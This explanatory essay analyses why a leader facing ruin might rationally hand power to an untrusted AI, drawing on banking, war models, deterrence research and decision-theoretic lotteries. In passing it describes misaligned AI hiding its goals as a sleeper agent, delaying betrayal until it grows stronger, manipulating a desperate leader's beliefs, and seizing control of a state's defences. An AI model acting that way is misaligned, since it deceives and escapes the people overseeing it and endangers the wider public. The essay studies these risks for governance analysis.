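# Why facing ruin can make empowering an untrusted AI look rational

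## What the claim says and where it comes from

People who expect to lose everything sometimes take risks that they would refuse if they felt safe. Economists and political scientists call one form of this behaviour "gambling for resurrection", in which someone chooses an action that will probably fail, because only its success can avert disaster. The idea developed in writing about insolvent banks and losing wars. As artificial intelligence (AI) improves, someone facing ruin may also be able to gamble in this way by handing power to an AI system that could turn on them.

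Suppose that a president is losing a war. Her army can hold the capital for a few more weeks at most, and the enemy has announced that it will execute her and her government. An AI system far better than her generals at planning and cyber attack could still turn the war around, but only if she gives it control of the remaining drones, the communications network and the arms factories. The offer might come from the company that built the system, or from the AI itself, as in the researcher Carl Shulman's account of AIs bargaining with states that have fallen behind. Nobody can vouch for the AI, and her own engineers suspect that it has hidden aims. A president at peace would refuse, but she sees that refusing would lead to her execution and that even a treacherous AI could hardly do much worse to her.

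The claim is that when someone's situation is already close to the worst they can imagine, it can be rational for them to empower an AI that may betray them, even though other people would suffer most of the harm from a betrayal. This combines three claims: that ruin changes what people choose, that the changed choice makes sense for the person choosing, and that most of the harm would fall on others. One can be true without the others. For example, a gambler who panics over his losses and doubles his stake may have no good reason to do so, while a dying patient who takes an untested drug may have an excellent reason and endanger nobody else. The president's case is worrying because all three claims could be true at once.

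Ruin here means an outcome that the decision-maker ranks close to the worst possible, such as execution, long imprisonment, conquest or bankruptcy. The decision-maker is the person or small group who chooses whether to empower the AI, such as a head of government, a rebel commander or a company chief. Empowering an AI means giving it resources, access or authority that nobody could easily take back, such as control of troops, rather than just asking it for advice on troop movements.

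### Why nobody can vouch for the AI

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. This does not require malice or a malfunction. Developers train a modern system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing out its goals, and different goals can produce the same good behaviour during testing. An AI that aims to save the president and an AI that aims to acquire her drones would both draw up an excellent counter-attack in the first week. So we can infer rather little from a system's good service while it is weak about what it will do once it is strong.

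An untrusted AI is one whose loyalty to its user nobody can confirm. It may be perfectly loyal, it may be misaligned, or it may serve some other human. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, concentrates on systems secretly loyal to an insider, such as the head of the company that made them. The report cites existing demonstrations of "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. It warns that testers could find a secret loyalty very hard to detect, especially when the developer has a large technical lead over them. A president with three weeks left would be very poorly placed to check for one.

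Taking the power back may be harder still. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders, and that this spreads power through a society. An AI workforce removes that dependence. Forethought is concerned about a human ruler whom nobody can then remove, but the same reasoning applies to an AI that stops obeying its ruler. To reverse the bargain, the president would need officers to retake the drones and engineers to shut the system down, and the more of their work she has already given to the AI, the fewer of them she will have.

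She could limit the danger to some extent by enlisting a weaker system, but it would also be less likely to save her, because the capabilities that make rescue possible are largely the ones that make betrayal dangerous. Forethought was writing about systems far more capable than those of 2025, and the argument is strongest for such systems.

The same report contains a remark that counts against the claim. A plotter might unwittingly use a deceptively misaligned AI, meaning one that hides its real goals, and the coup might succeed until the AI seized power for itself. Forethought thinks people would be less likely to use the system if the misalignment were obvious. That seems right for a plotter with a comfortable life to go back to. On the argument from ruin, it may apply less to someone without one, who may see the danger clearly and accept it anyway.

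### From insolvent banks to losing wars

The reasoning is much older than its application to AI. In the 1980s the economist Edward Kane studied American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits from households and lent mostly for housing. A surge in interest rates between 1979 and 1981 had wiped out the industry's net worth at market prices, yet regulators let many insolvent thrifts stay open. In *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, Kane (1987) described the industry as divided into the living and the living dead, and called the second group zombies.

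An insolvent "zombie" thrift could keep borrowing because the federal government guaranteed its deposits up to $100,000. Its owners had already lost their stake, so if they made a risky investment and it failed, the extra loss fell on the insurance fund and ultimately on taxpayers. If it paid off, the thrift might become solvent again and the owners would keep the gains. Kane (1987), in *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform*, compared these "last-ditch risky plays" to the Hail Mary pass in American football, the very long throw that a losing team attempts in the final seconds. He saw the same imbalance in the managers' careers. Failing to rescue a dying firm could do them little more damage, while success against the odds would bring them great personal glory.

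Besides a taste for risk, this explains why a failing manager might prefer a bad bet to a good one. Sound loans earn margins too small to cover a large shortfall. Kane later argued in *Europe's Zombie Megabanks and the Differential Regulatory Arrangements* that managers of a deeply insolvent bank turn to deals that lose money on average but offer a small chance of a very large payoff. By then he was calling these deals gambles for resurrection. Similarly, the president might reject a negotiated surrender that would save most of her country if it would not also save her.

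The origin of the phrase "gambling for resurrection" is unclear. Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, wrote of "endgame gambles" and said that regulators and politicians with short horizons had their own reasons to tolerate them. Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, put "gambling for resurrection" in quotation marks, as a label already in use. They thought the practice might explain much of the explosive growth in the thrifts' losses. However, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, found that distressed banks generally cut their risks.

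Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to heads of state. Their model is a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and may want something different. Here the citizens are the principal and the leader is the agent. The citizens want to deter leaders from being too eager to fight, or too timid to fight when they should. But the leader knows far more than they do about the enemy and the odds, so when a war goes wrong, the citizens cannot tell whether the decision was foolish or sensible but unlucky.

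So citizens judge by results, and a leader who loses a war loses office. This rule discourages reckless leaders from starting wars, but citizens will sometimes remove a good leader who made the best possible decision in a hard case. The rule also changes what a leader wants once a war is going badly. Suppose she privately puts the chance of recovery at one in ten and knows that another year of fighting will kill a great many people. Citizens who knew what she knows would stop. But if she stops now, they will see a defeat and remove her for certain, whereas fighting on gives her a one-in-ten chance of staying. Losing later would also mean removal, so the additional deaths don't increase her punishment. Downs and Rocke call this effect paradoxical because the mechanism citizens need to deter adventurous leaders also keeps a losing leader fighting.

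The result might seem to depend on the citizens' ignorance. In that case better information would cure it, and the president's gamble would look like a failure of oversight. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, built a model without that ingredient. Everyone in it knows the state of the war, and the leader has no inborn liking for risk. She simply needs the backing of more than half of her selectorate, the group whose support keeps her in power. Score the outcome of the war from 0 (total defeat) to 1 (total victory), and let each member's probability of supporting her equal that score. With *n* members and an outcome *x*, her chance of keeping office is approximately

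Φ[√*n* (*x* − ½)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the S-shaped curve that climbs slowly, then steeply, then slowly again.

Because the curve is S-shaped, a gamble can raise a losing leader's chance of survival and lower a winning leader's, even if the two are equally brave and sensible. With a selectorate of 200, the formula gives a leader about an 8 percent chance of survival if she settles a war that stands at 0.4, somewhat worse than even. A strategy with even odds of ending at 0.2 or 0.6 keeps the country's average outcome at 0.4 but raises her chance to about 46 percent. A leader whose war stands at 0.6 has about a 92 percent chance if she settles, and a gamble of the same size (even odds of 0.4 or 0.8) cuts it to about 54 percent.

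Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany in the winter of 1916–17. On their reading, the German political leadership needed a peace good enough to survive on and could not get one from Britain, so it let its submarines sink merchant ships without restriction, although it knew that the Americans would probably join its enemies as a result. Because this is a single case and Goemans and Fey built the model themselves, it can show only that the reasoning fits. The German leaders resemble the president in that they understood the danger and went ahead. But the submarines, though they could fail or provoke a new enemy, could not turn against Germany themselves, as an untrusted AI might turn against the president.

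That difference affects how well the older theory supports the argument. In both models of war, the worst a leader can suffer is removal from office, so once removal is certain she has nothing more to lose. Neither model includes the possibility that an AI betrays its user, which might harm the president's family, her people and everybody else. Whether this deters her depends on how much she still cares about a world she does not expect to live in. If she cares a great deal, she still has much to lose even though she expects to die, and the argument is considerably weaker.

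### Rational, wise and justified

Calling the gamble rational means only that no available option serves the decision-maker better, given what she believes and cares about. The choice can still be very unwise, because her beliefs may be wrong. Someone who badly needs a rescue has a strong motive to overestimate its chances, and an AI seeking the job has a strong motive to help her do so.

A rational choice can still be unjustified. The manager of a zombie thrift may be rational to gamble with taxpayers' money, but the taxpayers still have grounds for complaint. Economists call this risk-shifting, where the gains go to the person who chooses and the losses fall largely on others. In the thrift crisis, those losses were enormous but finite. Romer and Weingast report that at the start of the 1990s, official estimates of the cost to taxpayers exceeded $300 billion over the coming decade. An AI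 that took lasting control of one or more states could harm people in countries that had no part in the war, and possibly all of humanity.

If the enemy intends to massacre the whole population, the leader's citizens may want her to take the gamble as much as she does. The conflict of interest that Downs and Rocke's model depends on then mostly disappears within the country. But she would still be in conflict with neighbouring states and later generations, who would share the risk of a betrayal and gain little from the rescue.

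No leader is known to have made this bargain with an AI, so all the evidence is indirect. Historians and political scientists have records of what happens to leaders who lose wars, which help show how often such leaders face ruin. Banks and firms close to insolvency show what people do when further losses fall on somebody else, though bankrupt managers usually keep their lives and freedom. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of earlier losses on risk-taking, but only for small stakes. Wargames and formal models of AI races include AI but not the fear of death. The conduct of AI companies and governments under competitive pressure is the closest evidence in subject matter. Most of them, however, risk losing only a market or a lead if they hold back, which is much less serious than the execution the president faces.

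## The choice as a lottery: how ruin removes the downside

The president with three weeks left is in effect deciding whether to enter a lottery. If she gives the AI control of her drones, networks and factories, one of three things will happen. With probability *r*, the AI wins the war and stays loyal, an outcome she values at *V*. With probability *c*, it uses what she has given it for its own ends, which she values at *B*. Otherwise it changes nothing, and she gets the default outcome *D* that she expected all along. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the value of the gamble:

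*rV* + *cB* + (1 − *r* − *c*)*D*

If she refuses, she gets *D*. So she should gamble when the sum above is greater than *D*. Multiplying out the last term and cancelling *D* from both sides leaves

*r*(*V* − *D*) > *c*(*D* − *B*)

Here *V* − *D* is how much better off a rescue would make her, and *D* − *B* is how much worse off a betrayal would make her. The condition multiplies each by its probability and compares them. A worse default changes both sides at once, because as *D* falls she has more to gain from a rescue and less to lose from a betrayal. As long as betrayal is worse than the default, the condition also gives the worst odds she should accept:

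*c*/*r* < (*V* − *D*)/(*D* − *B*)

Suppose that she puts rescue at 100 and betrayal at 0. The limit then depends only on her default outcome.

| What she expects if she refuses | *D* | Most chances of betrayal she should accept for each chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Secure in office | 80 | 1/4 |
| Serious trouble | 50 | 1 |
| Long imprisonment | 10 | 9 |
| Execution | 0 | no limit |

If the AI has a 10 percent chance of saving the leader, the secure leader should refuse once the chance of betrayal passes 2.5 percent. The leader facing prison should accept almost any chance of betrayal up to 90 percent, and the leader facing execution should accept any chance at all.

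As *D* falls, the limit rises slowly at first and then very fast. It rises by only 0.75 as *D* falls from 80 to 50, but from 9 to 19 as *D* falls from 10 to 5. So the argument applies fully only to people very close to the bottom of their own scale, and a president who expects to lose an election and some friends is far from it.

Saying that prison is worth 10 means she would be indifferent between certain prison and a lottery with a 10 percent chance of rescue and a 90 percent chance of betrayal. The nine-to-one limit comes directly from that definition and is not evidence of how leaders facing prison behave. The model shows only what follows if someone ranks the outcomes this way.

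### Why this needs no taste for risk

In every row of the table, the leader applies the same rule, with the same values for rescue and betrayal. The results don't depend on the leader enjoying danger or making a mistake. Any psychological pull towards risk after a loss would be an additional effect.

The result also holds when someone faces a long series of choices. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, calculated the best strategy for a risk-neutral decision-maker who can never recover once her position falls to zero. In one version, her position declines on average whatever she does. A safe move loses 16 points. A risky move has a 40 percent chance of gaining 30 points and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. While she is well above zero, the safe move is best because it loses slightly less on average. But once she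 has 16 points or fewer, the safe move is certain to ruin her, so the best strategy is to gamble. Gambling was the best strategy in the states nearest catastrophe in all 69 declining environments that Chen tested. Like Kane writing about the thrifts, Chen compares this to a Hail Mary pass.

The reverse happens when her position tends to improve. Chen's example has a safe move that gains 1 point and a risky one that gains about 5 on average but can lose 30. The best strategy is still to play safe whenever a loss would bring the total to zero. So gambling when close to ruin is justified only if the cautious option also leads to ruin. A government in a weak position that is slowly recovering has good reason to be careful with an untrusted AI.

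Some evidence suggests that people respond this way. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, assume that people try above all to meet their basic needs. On that assumption, someone who can just meet them has a lot to lose and should avoid risk, while someone who can't has little to lose and should take it. The researchers asked 472 adults in Britain and France to choose between a 50 percent chance of €800 and various certain sums. As people's sense of security fell, they took fewer risks at first and then more. This fits the idea that people in trouble are cautious until caution stops protecting them, but the sums were hypothetical and modest, so the result is weak evidence of how someone facing execution would choose.

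### How institutions can create the same gamble

The lottery takes the president's values as given, while Goemans and Fey's model of war derives them from domestic politics. In their model, keeping office is worth 1 to the leader and losing it is worth 0, whatever happens to the country.

Goemans and Fey also let the leader design her own gamble, as long as the country's average outcome stays the same. The losing leader whose war stands at 0.4 has about an 8 percent chance of keeping office if she settles. If we apply their method to her case, her best gamble has about a 65 percent chance of ending the war at 0.61 and a 35 percent chance of total defeat. It raises her chance of keeping office to about 62 percent. She risks total defeat because she would lose office after a milder defeat anyway, and making the losing outcome worse allows a higher chance of winning for the same average.

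The appeal of the most extreme gamble depends heavily on the assumption that removal from office is always worth 0 to the leader. Goemans and Fey acknowledge that a leader removed after total defeat may face a far worse fate than one removed after a moderate setback, but they leave the question to later work. If total defeat does bring a worse fate, the most extreme gamble becomes less attractive, just as empowering an untrusted AI does when betrayal is worse than the default.

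Their account of Germany's submarine decision shows officials arguing about this. In January 1917 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, asked what position Germany would be in if the admirals were wrong. The Admiralty replied by asking what position he expected to be in by autumn if Germany had not made proper use of its submarines and exhaustion forced it to beg for peace. The chancellor had asked about *B*, and the Admiralty answered with *D*. Karl Helfferich, the interior secretary, had argued the opposite the previous August. He thought Germany's position could still get much worse, and he saw no sense in escaping one serious situation by entering a more serious one unless Germany had some way to counter American intervention.

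### When the argument fails

The leader facing execution accepts any odds only because the example gives execution and betrayal the same value. Betrayal could easily be worse. The AI might torture her or kill her children, and she may also care what it does to strangers. If she puts betrayal at −10 and execution at 0, she should accept at most ten chances of betrayal for each chance of rescue. At −50, the limit is two. At −400, it is one chance of betrayal for every four of rescue, so she should be as cautious as the secure leader in the table, even though she faces certain execution otherwise.

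*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a choice can depend on a limit to losses. It models an AI agent that must stop when its budget reaches zero and cannot lose more than it has left. In one example, an AI assistant has a budget of 10 points and one more answer to give. A moderate answer has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise loses 20, for an average gain of 7. An extreme answer has a 95 percent chance of gaining 10 and otherwise loses 100, for an average gain of 4.5. But because the assistant can lose only the 10 points it has, its average gains are 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one, so it chooses the extreme answer. If it had to bear the full loss of 100, it would choose the moderate one. The president's death may limit what can happen to her, but not what can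 happen to the people she loves.

A delay before betrayal can strengthen the president's case for enlisting the AI. An AI that saved her and seized power ten years later would still have given her ten years. If she values that outcome at 30 and execution at 0, she should enlist the AI even if she is certain that it will betray her. This case is plausible because an AI with hidden goals might prefer to wait until it had more power. The delay would benefit people in other countries much less, because they were not about to die.

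The president may also have other options, in which case *D* should be the value of the best one. If she could flee to a safe country and values exile at 40, she should accept at most three chances of betrayal for every two of rescue, where before there was no limit. A counter-attack by her own army, with a 15 percent chance of success, would be worth 15 if failure meant execution. If this were her best option, *D* would be 15, and she should accept at most about 5.7 chances of betrayal for each chance of rescue. If the odds with the AI are worse than that, she can still gamble for resurrection by ordering the counter-attack, without bringing in something that might turn on her.

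Peace terms are the most obvious alternative in a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that under very broad conditions there are settlements that two rational states would both prefer to a risky and costly fight. But a settlement that suits the president's state may still lead to her execution. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, propose that leaders concede more for peace when losing office would harm them less. A credible offer of exile from the enemy would raise *D* and might remove her reason to turn to the AI.

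Leaders sometimes rule out the alternatives to a gamble themselves. According to Goemans and Fey, Britain's leaders could reward the working class for its wartime sacrifices by extending the vote, so they depended less on what they won in the war. Germany's leaders refused to consider significant reform, so they needed territory and reparations to stay in power. They faced ruin without a gamble only because they had ruled out giving up some of their privileges.

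A president with nothing to lose still has no reason to gamble on the AI unless it can improve the president's chances. If it cannot, *r* is zero and the condition fails, even if the president faces execution. Only what the AI adds counts, so if an allied army has a 30 percent chance of relieving the capital anyway, that chance belongs in *D*.

The default may also be less certain than it looks. The enemy has said it will execute her, but it may have said so to frighten her government into collapse. If there is a one-in-five chance that it would let her go into exile instead, her default is worth 8 rather than 0. She should then still accept a very dangerous bargain, but only up to eleven or twelve chances of betrayal for each chance of rescue.

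### Whether it pays to wait

Even when gambling on the AI is better than accepting the default, waiting may be better than either. Suppose a leader faces prison, and the AI has a 40 percent chance of being loyal and saving her and a 60 percent chance of betraying her. Enlisting it immediately is worth 40. Now suppose her engineers could determine with certainty in two weeks whether it is loyal, with a 10 percent chance that the capital falls first. She would enlist the AI if it passed and go to prison if it failed. This plan is worth 42.4, so she should wait.

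A leader facing execution should not wait to test the AI. Enlisting it immediately is also worth 40 to her, but waiting is worth only 36. The test is useless to her because it can only reveal which of two equally bad ends is coming, and she might lose her chance of rescue while she waits. I think this is one of the model's most worrying results, because the leader most willing to empower an untrusted AI also has the least reason to find out whether it is safe.

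In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies similar reasoning to everyone now alive. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since without it everyone alive today will eventually die. Counting only years of life, someone with 40 years left who stood to gain 1,000 should accept up to a 96 percent chance of immediate death. Bostrom's models are more elaborate, but in them too it is often better to accept a high chance of catastrophe. For many settings, though, the best course is to move quickly to build the system and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, because people who have some time left can benefit from making it safer.

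Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the impersonal aim of minimising existential risk. A model that takes society's point of view can give a very different answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a benevolent planner who weighs faster growth from AI against the risk of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer (risk aversion above one), the planner will accept very little risk, however fast the economy grows. In one case the planner accepts a long-run extinction hazard of at most about 0.00009. Much of the disagreement is about *V* and *D*. Bostrom's patient is dying and hopes for a vastly longer life, whereas the planner's society is doing tolerably well and would gain only a limited amount from becoming much richer.

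### Getting the numbers wrong

The president doesn't know *r*, *c* or *D*, so she has to act on estimates. Suppose she expects prison and gives the AI a 20 percent chance of saving her and a 50 percent chance of betraying her. The gamble is then worth 23 and refusing is worth 10. Even if the true chance of rescue were half her estimate, she would be right to accept. But if the true chances are 5 percent for rescue and 80 percent for betrayal, the gamble is worth only 6.5 and she should refuse.

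An error about *D* can do as much damage. If she is right about the AI but wrong about her enemies, and defeat would leave her with a life worth 30, the gamble is worth 29 and she should refuse. The closer she believes *D* is to *B*, the less her estimate of the AI's loyalty affects her decision. If she believes *D* is no better than *B*, that estimate has no effect, and whether she chooses well depends only on whether she is right about her own prospects.

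In the survey by de Courson and colleagues, risk-taking followed the predicted pattern when the researchers used people's own sense of how likely they were to lose their home, job or means of living, but not when they compared household income with unavoidable costs. The objective measure may have missed something, such as savings or family support. But if people's choices do depend on how likely they think ruin is, a leader who wrongly believes she is doomed will gamble as readily as one who is.

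Leaders may also overrate their chances of rescue. Theorists disagree about how far such optimism explains war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey popularised the view that war is more likely when two states disagree about their relative power. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2010) defends a version of this view against critics who argued that such optimism could not lead rational states to fight. That debate concerns rational leaders with different information, whereas a frightened president also badly wants to believe that she will be rescued. The German case suggests that better judgement may not be enough to stop her, because General Erich Ludendorff distrusted the navy's promises and backed the submarines anyway. He did not expect them to bring England to its knees, but he hoped that a shortage of shipping would make it ready for a "sensible peace".

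By the time she makes the decision, the president may be getting much of her advice from an AI, possibly the one asking for control. Even an honest adviser could have poor judgement about gambling. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, placed bets from a balance of $100. It went bankrupt in 2 percent of runs when the stake was fixed at $70, in 5 percent when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and in 85 percent when it could choose a new stake every round under the same $70 cap. The researchers attribute this to chasing losses. In a similar comparison, the bankruptcy rate of another small model, Gemma-2-9B, rose from 1 to 15 percent. These were weak models playing with pretend money, and a far more capable adviser might do much better. But a leader who is losing a war can also raise the stake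 after every defeat, so it would be worth testing a military adviser for this habit before relying on it.

A dishonest AI adviser would struggle to convince the president that it is loyal, since she already suspects it. But it can make her suspicions irrelevant to the decision by convincing her that she is otherwise certain to die and that the best outcome it offers is better than that. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, imagines an American AI making such an appeal in 2030. The AI insists that it needs full control of the country's defences to stop a Chinese AI from destroying the free world, and it gets that control shortly before the two systems wreck most of the world's technology. The story is fiction and doesn't prove anything about what real systems will do, but it suggests that the president should get her estimate of *D* from someone other than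 the AI. She probably can't verify the AI's loyalty in three weeks, but her diplomats can ask the enemy whether she would be allowed to leave.

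## Why threats fail against people with nothing left to lose

The president's neighbours have good reason to stop her from handing her drones and factories to an AI that nobody can vouch for. They could threaten to execute any leader who does so, which would be deterrence by punishment, or threatening to harm whoever commits an act. They could also prepare to jam her networks and destroy the computers the AI runs on, which would be deterrence by denial, or making the act likely to fail. A secure leader would worry about both. A leader who already expects to be executed has no reason to fear the threat of execution, but she still cares very much whether the AI can save her.

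### Adding a punishment to the lottery

Let *G* be the value of the gamble when nobody threatens her, which is the sum *rV* + *cB* + (1 − *r* − *c*)*D* from before. Now suppose that her neighbours will catch and punish her with probability *q*, whatever the AI does, and that she values the punishment at *P*. She should gamble if

(1 − *q*)*G* + *qP* > *D*

or, after rearranging, if

(1 − *q*)(*G* − *D*) > *q*(*D* − *P*)

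The threat's force depends on *D* − *P*, the gap between the outcome she already expects (*D*) and the punishment (*P*). As that gap narrows, the threat deters her less. Once the two are equal, she should gamble whenever she would have gambled without the threat, unless the punishment is certain.

Suppose the AI has a 40 percent chance of saving a leader and a 20 percent chance of betraying her, and that she values rescue at 100 and both betrayal and punishment at 0. A secure leader would refuse these odds even without a threat. The others would accept them, and the table shows the chance of punishment needed to deter them.

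| What she expects if she refuses | *D* | Value of the gamble without a threat | Chance of punishment needed to deter her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious trouble | 50 | 60 | 17% |
| Long imprisonment | 10 | 44 | 77% |
| Execution | 0 | 40 | 100% |

Even these figures overstate how well the threat deters. If the AI rescued the president, she would command a victorious army, so her neighbours could probably arrest her only if the AI had made no difference. If so, deterring the leader in serious trouble would take a 50 percent chance of punishment. Even certain punishment would not deter the leader who expects prison, because the gamble would still be worth 40 to her and refusing only 10.

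A harsher punishment helps deter a leader only if it is worse than what she already expects, and a government that obeys its own laws can threaten nothing worse than execution. Threatening to punish her for losing the war can backfire. If the enemy promises to hang the whole government after its defeat, the promise lowers *D*, which makes the gamble more attractive and weakens any separate penalty for using the AI. If it moves her from the first row of the table to the second, her neighbours need a 77 percent chance of catching her to deter her, instead of 17 percent.

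Denial, unlike a threat, reduces the AI's chance of rescuing the leader. If sabotage disables the AI completely, the chances of rescue and betrayal both fall to zero, and even the most desperate leader gains nothing by enlisting it. But partial denial is much weaker. A leader who faces execution and thinks betrayal would be no worse should still take a 1 percent chance of rescue if she has no better option. If she could instead launch a counter-attack with a 15 percent chance of success, her neighbours need only reduce the AI's chance of rescuing her below 15 percent to make the counter-attack the better choice.

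### Penalties with nothing left to add

Cesare Beccaria described a version of this problem in 1764. He argued that if a state punishes two crimes equally, nothing discourages people from committing the more harmful one when they gain more from it. *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (Iyengar, 2008) takes its title from an English proverb that makes a similar point, that a thief who will hang for stealing a lamb may as well take the sheep.

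Marginal deterrence is economists' term for the effect of adding a further penalty for a worse act. As Iyengar describes the debate, Gary Becker's 1968 model implied that the cheapest way to prevent crime was to impose the maximum punishment for every offence and catch only a few offenders. George Stigler replied in 1970 that this would mainly affect whether people committed crimes at all, and that penalties had to rise with the harm to influence which crimes they committed. An enemy that has already promised to execute the president for fighting the war has no greater penalty to threaten if she also empowers an AI.

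Civil law has a similar gap. Courts can make people pay for the harm they cause, but only up to what they own. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets has a 10 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident, and could remove the danger for $500,000. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it prevents an expected loss of $10 million. But the firm can lose only its $1 million, so its own expected loss is $100,000 and it saves money by leaving the danger in place. The same limit applies to the president, who can lose at most a life that she already expects to lose.

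### What harsher sentences did to violence

Between 1993 and 1995, 24 American states passed "three strikes" laws. Most of them required a life sentence, with no release for at least 25 years, after a third conviction for a serious violent crime. A robber with two such convictions could then expect nearly the same penalty for another robbery as for murder, so he had less reason to spare a witness who could identify him.

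*The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws* (Marvell and Moody, 2001) compared homicide rates in all 50 states from 1970 to 1998, allowing for differences in age, income, unemployment and prison population. It associated the laws with 10 to 12 percent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 percent more in the long run. Homicide was falling across the country, but it fell less in the states with the laws. Other violent crime rose by only 1 or 2 percent, which fits the idea that some robbers were killing witnesses rather than committing more robberies.

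One reason for doubt, which Shavell pointed out in 1992, is that killing a witness may raise the chance of capture, because the police work harder on murders. In 1997 they solved 66 percent of murders and only 26 percent of reported robberies. Marvell and Moody answer that the killings could be very rare and still matter, since one additional homicide for every thousand violent crimes would raise the homicide rate by about 17 percent. It is harder to explain why California and Georgia, which had the most severe laws, showed the smallest increases, when most of the other states hardly used their laws. The short-run estimate also falls to 7 or 8 percent if New York is excluded. New York had no such law, and its homicides dropped by 62 percent in five years.

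The news agency UPI (2002) reported that criminologists in Alabama later obtained similar results for cities, with increases of 13 to 14 percent in the short term and 16 to 24 percent in the long term. But they studied the same laws over much the same years, so the same unrelated differences between states could have affected their results too.

An offender facing arrest is closer to the president's position than one planning a robbery, who can still call it off. Moody, Marvell and Kaminski (2002), in *Unintended Consequences*, estimated that killings of police officers rose by 44 percent after the laws. The average state had only 1.2 such killings a year, so the increase is about one more every two years. The estimate is fragile because it is based on such small numbers.

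Iyengar studied individual offenders under California's law. After two strikes, any further felony could bring 25 years to life, so theft and robbery carried the same sentence. Using records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego, she estimated that the law cut reoffending by 28 percent among those facing a third strike. But those who did reoffend were 9 percentage points more likely to commit a violent crime. Murder became less common, which she attributed to the death penalty, because murder could still bring a harsher punishment. She acknowledged that the law might have deterred more thieves than violent criminals, without pushing anyone towards violence.

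Her estimates depend on comparing people who had committed the same crimes in different orders. She believed that a burglary followed by a theft counted as two strikes, and a theft followed by a burglary as one. David Roodman's review for Open Philanthropy, *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, points out that only serious or violent felonies counted as strikes, so both offenders would have had one strike. If so, her two groups faced the same sentences, and her results deserve little weight.

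Some evidence suggests that the threat of a third strike did deter people. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) compared offenders who had two strikes with offenders who had been tried twice for crimes that count as strikes but were convicted of a lesser crime in one of the trials. Police rearrested those with two strikes about 15 percent less often. Open Philanthropy reanalysed the data and found that nearly all of this difference came from drug offences, and that the two-strike group had fewer previous arrests. Its review found little convincing evidence that longer sentences deter crime overall in the United States today.

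These studies therefore give only weak support to the claim that equal penalties provoke worse crimes. They give better reason to doubt that severe penalties deter much, even among people who still have their freedom to lose.

### When prosecution gives leaders a reason to fight on

In 1979, the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin fled as his enemies advanced on Kampala, and he eventually settled comfortably in Saudi Arabia. In 2011, Muammar Gaddafi of Libya fought to the death, although several states had offered him sanctuary. In a draft conference paper, *The Price of Justice*, Krcmaric (2014) argues that international prosecution helps explain the difference, because a leader whom foreign courts might try for atrocities could no longer rely on a safe life abroad.

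To test this, Krcmaric compared the periods before and after Britain's 1998 arrest of Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet, the first time a foreign state had arrested a leader for international crimes. Before the arrest, leaders responsible for atrocities were about as likely as others to go into exile. Afterwards they were about seven times less likely to do so, and civil conflicts lasted longer when such leaders were in power. Because the design depends on a single date, any other change after 1998 that affected brutal leaders in particular could produce the same pattern.

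The political scientist Michael Gilligan had reached the opposite conclusion in a 2006 formal model. He argued that the International Criminal Court would not prolong the rule of brutal leaders and would deter some atrocities. In his model, states could refuse asylum to a leader if they knew he would then surrender to the court. Krcmaric replies that Gilligan assumes a state can shelter such a leader without harm to itself, but that powerful democracies can put pressure on the host. Krcmaric also noted in 2014 that no head of state had ever surrendered voluntarily.

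Fear of prosecution may keep a secure leader from committing atrocities, but once he has committed them, it gives him a reason to keep fighting. A law against empowering untrusted AI could have the same flaw. It might deter leaders while they were safe, but a president who had already broken it would have less reason to shut the system down and surrender. Offering her amnesty or safe exile would give her a reason to stop, though leaders who expected such an offer would have less to fear from breaking the law.

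### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

The best-known proposal for deterring states from dangerous uses of AI relies mostly on denial. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power will let a rival gain unchallenged dominance through AI. A rival that controlled the AI could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it would put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore disable the rival's project before it was finished. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers.

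The proposed ladder of actions starts with spying and covert tampering with an AI's training, then moves to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and then to missile strikes. All the forms of sabotage are denial, since they stop the AI from working. At the top of the ladder, a state could attack or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI, which is punishment. Sabotage is also partly punishment, because the victim loses an expensive project, but money matters little to a government that expects to be conquered.

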